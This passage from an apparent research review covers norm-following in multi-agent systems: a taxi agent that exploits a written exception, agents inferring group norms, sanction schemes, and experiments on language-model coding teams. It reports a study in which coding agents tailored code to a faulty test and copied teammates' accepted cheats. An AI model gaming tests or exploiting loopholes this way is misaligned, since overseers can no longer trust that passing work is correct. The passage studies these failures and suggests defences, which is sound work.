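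An operator can also override the avatars. For each norm, the taxi's state contains a setting of "on", "off" or "leave it to the avatars", and the taxi learns to respond to these settings through random overrides during training. Suspending a norm in an ordered restraining bolt needs no such training. Three norms give $3^3 = 27$ combinations of settings. Because an attacker could misuse the settings, Alcaraz suggests leaving them out for the most sensitive norms. A new norm still requires new training, so an operator can quickly make only the changes that somebody anticipated.

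Strict priority may be too rigid for some uses, so Alcaraz adds a variant with a tolerance. The variant filters actions the same way as the value-based learner in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, but its tolerance is also meant to let the taxi accept a small risk of a violation for a higher reward. The tolerance applies afresh at every choice, so a tolerance of one violation doesn't limit the taxi to one violation per trip. Tercan and Prabhu found the same problem with slack.

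On a 10-by-10 grid, the strict version learned to deliver its passenger with no violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. On another map, the strict version took the longer route, while a taxi with a tolerance of 1 cut across the pavement, earning more reward but committing one violation.

In one test, an exception allowed the taxi to speed in the evening if it had a passenger on board, because the customer would otherwise be late. When Alcaraz removed the penalty for waiting without a passenger, the taxi delayed the pickup until evening and then drove fast, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. The log shows no violations, so only someone who asks why the taxi waited would notice a problem. The fault is in the written exception, which should not cover a delay that the taxi caused.

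### Agents that learn norms from one another

Norms can also come from the other agents. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, study newcomers who join a group and have to infer its rules by watching. Their model, the norm-augmented Markov game, gives every agent a belief about which norms the group shares. Let $\nu(h)$ be 1 if an agent's history $h$ violates norm $\nu$ and 0 otherwise. Agent $i$ then acts on the reward

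$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu)\,C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

where $P_i(\nu)$ is the probability it assigns to the norm and $C_i(\nu)$ is how much it minds breaking it. When others repeatedly pass up a reward that a norm would forbid, the probability of that norm rises.

In the tests, agents with individual rewards picked apples and had to keep a river clean so that the apples would grow back. A newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms, out of 68 it considered possible. Within 300 steps, it learned most of the five. On average, it recognised 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, which amounts to roughly four real norms and nine extra ones. Some of the extra norms followed logically from real ones. Others came from coincidence. The river was never very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when it was and concluded that moving was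 then forbidden.

The newcomer learned one obligation badly. Farmers had to pay the cleaners in apples, but they often failed because they had to catch up with the cleaners first, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that the norm might not exist. When new agents regularly replaced old ones, a prohibition survived even with lifespans of only 50 steps, but obligations weren't reliably passed on even with lifespans of 600. A rescue team that learned this way might learn to keep off the stairs but not to send a medic.

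Groups that started without norms eventually agreed on some, many of which served no purpose. Nobody had written these norms or could revise them.

### Who pays for sanctions

Oldenburg and Tan's agents comply with norms because their designers made them averse to violations. If some agents lack this aversion, the others can punish them for violations. According to Oldenburg and Tan, these sanctions would provide evidence that a norm exists and give agents a motive to follow it.

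Sun and colleagues describe such a system for agents with individual rewards and no central authority. A detector classifies agents as compliant or defective from their actions and rewards. Compliant agents then learn from a changed reward:

$$R'_i = R_i - B \times (\text{average reward of the agents classified as defective})$$

Suppose an agent can earn 5 points by picking fruit while a violator earns 10, or 3 points by obstructing the violator, who then earns 4. With $B = 0.5$, the agent's score subtracts half the violator's reward from its own, so picking fruit scores $5 - 5 = 0$ and obstruction scores $3 - 2 = 1$. The agent therefore obstructs and gives up 2 points of real reward. Sun and colleagues assume that at least 80% of agents comply from the start. In simulations with a shared resource, boycotts changed the payoffs so that mutual compliance became a Nash equilibrium.

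But an agent could do better still by obeying the rule and leaving the boycott to others, since it would benefit from deterrence and keep its 2 points. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) call people's willingness to make such sacrifices a fundamental puzzle in research on human cooperation. Designers of artificial agents usually solve it by giving agents an incentive to punish, either a reward from the environment or a private benefit, such as the removal of a competitor.

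Sarkar and colleagues focus on a different problem, getting everyone to punish the same things. In their model, an institution, such as a court or a group of elders, classifies behaviour as punishable or not. The institution works if no agent gains by applying another standard while the rest follow it. The researchers gave a language-model agent a module for working out which institution a group follows. In a fruit-harvesting game, this agent identified the right institution faster than an agent without the module and was better at ignoring institutions that nobody followed. The other agents followed fixed programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning agents would keep punishing when doing so lowers their own reward.

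When a team shares one reward, a fine taken from that reward affects every member equally, so it can't single out the violator. Physically blocking the violator is worse, because it takes two robots away from the rescue. Warning the teammate or reporting the violation disrupts the work much less, but it works only if the other agents or a person respond.

### Teams of language-model agents

Experiments with language models provide evidence on who should hold these jobs, although the agents don't learn together as a reinforcement-learning team does. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues compared many ways of organising a manager and eight coders. The table shows how much some of them raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team. The estimates adjust for differences between the five models. The last column gives the share of each gain that disappears after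 accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it:

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

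The safety lead mostly handled enforcement. Teams with a lead checked and repaired the finished program more often. The written specification didn't increase testing. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious in their own part of the work, which would explain why the two measures worked best together. But this breakdown is a statistical estimate based on another language model's reading of the agents' transcripts.

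Discussion and review were less dependable. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the more capable models. Reviews by separate agents, the other coders or the manager didn't reliably close the gap, and asking reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system made little difference. A reviewer can approve eight modules that are each acceptable without noticing that the combined program sends sick patients home.

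In another task, teams built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents was 3 percentage points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models. Mythos Preview had shown the largest gap on sepsis. Giving teams both a specification and a lead nearly closed the gap for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, for which 8 points remained. Testing and fixing consistently explained the gap for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

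*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows what can happen when the written norm and the detector conflict. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish honestly. But an automatic check labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. With the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, 94% when they saw a teammate's accepted cheat in a shared record, and 4% when they saw only honest work there.

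The label acted as a competing norm. Some agents said they copied earlier cheats because those cheats had been accepted. But permission was only part of the explanation, because the record also contained working code for passing the faulty test. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, about a third, cheated themselves, although the cheat was nearly always labelled "rejected". Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

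Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat before the cheat had a label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the check had accepted the cheat. A similar note in the shared record had almost no effect. In a separate test with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. So a chat can help a team enforce a norm if somebody uses it to state the norm, although Srinivasan and colleagues found that simply providing a chat was unreliable.

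The cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. For systems that share work this way, Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and making sure warnings reach the team before anything is accepted.
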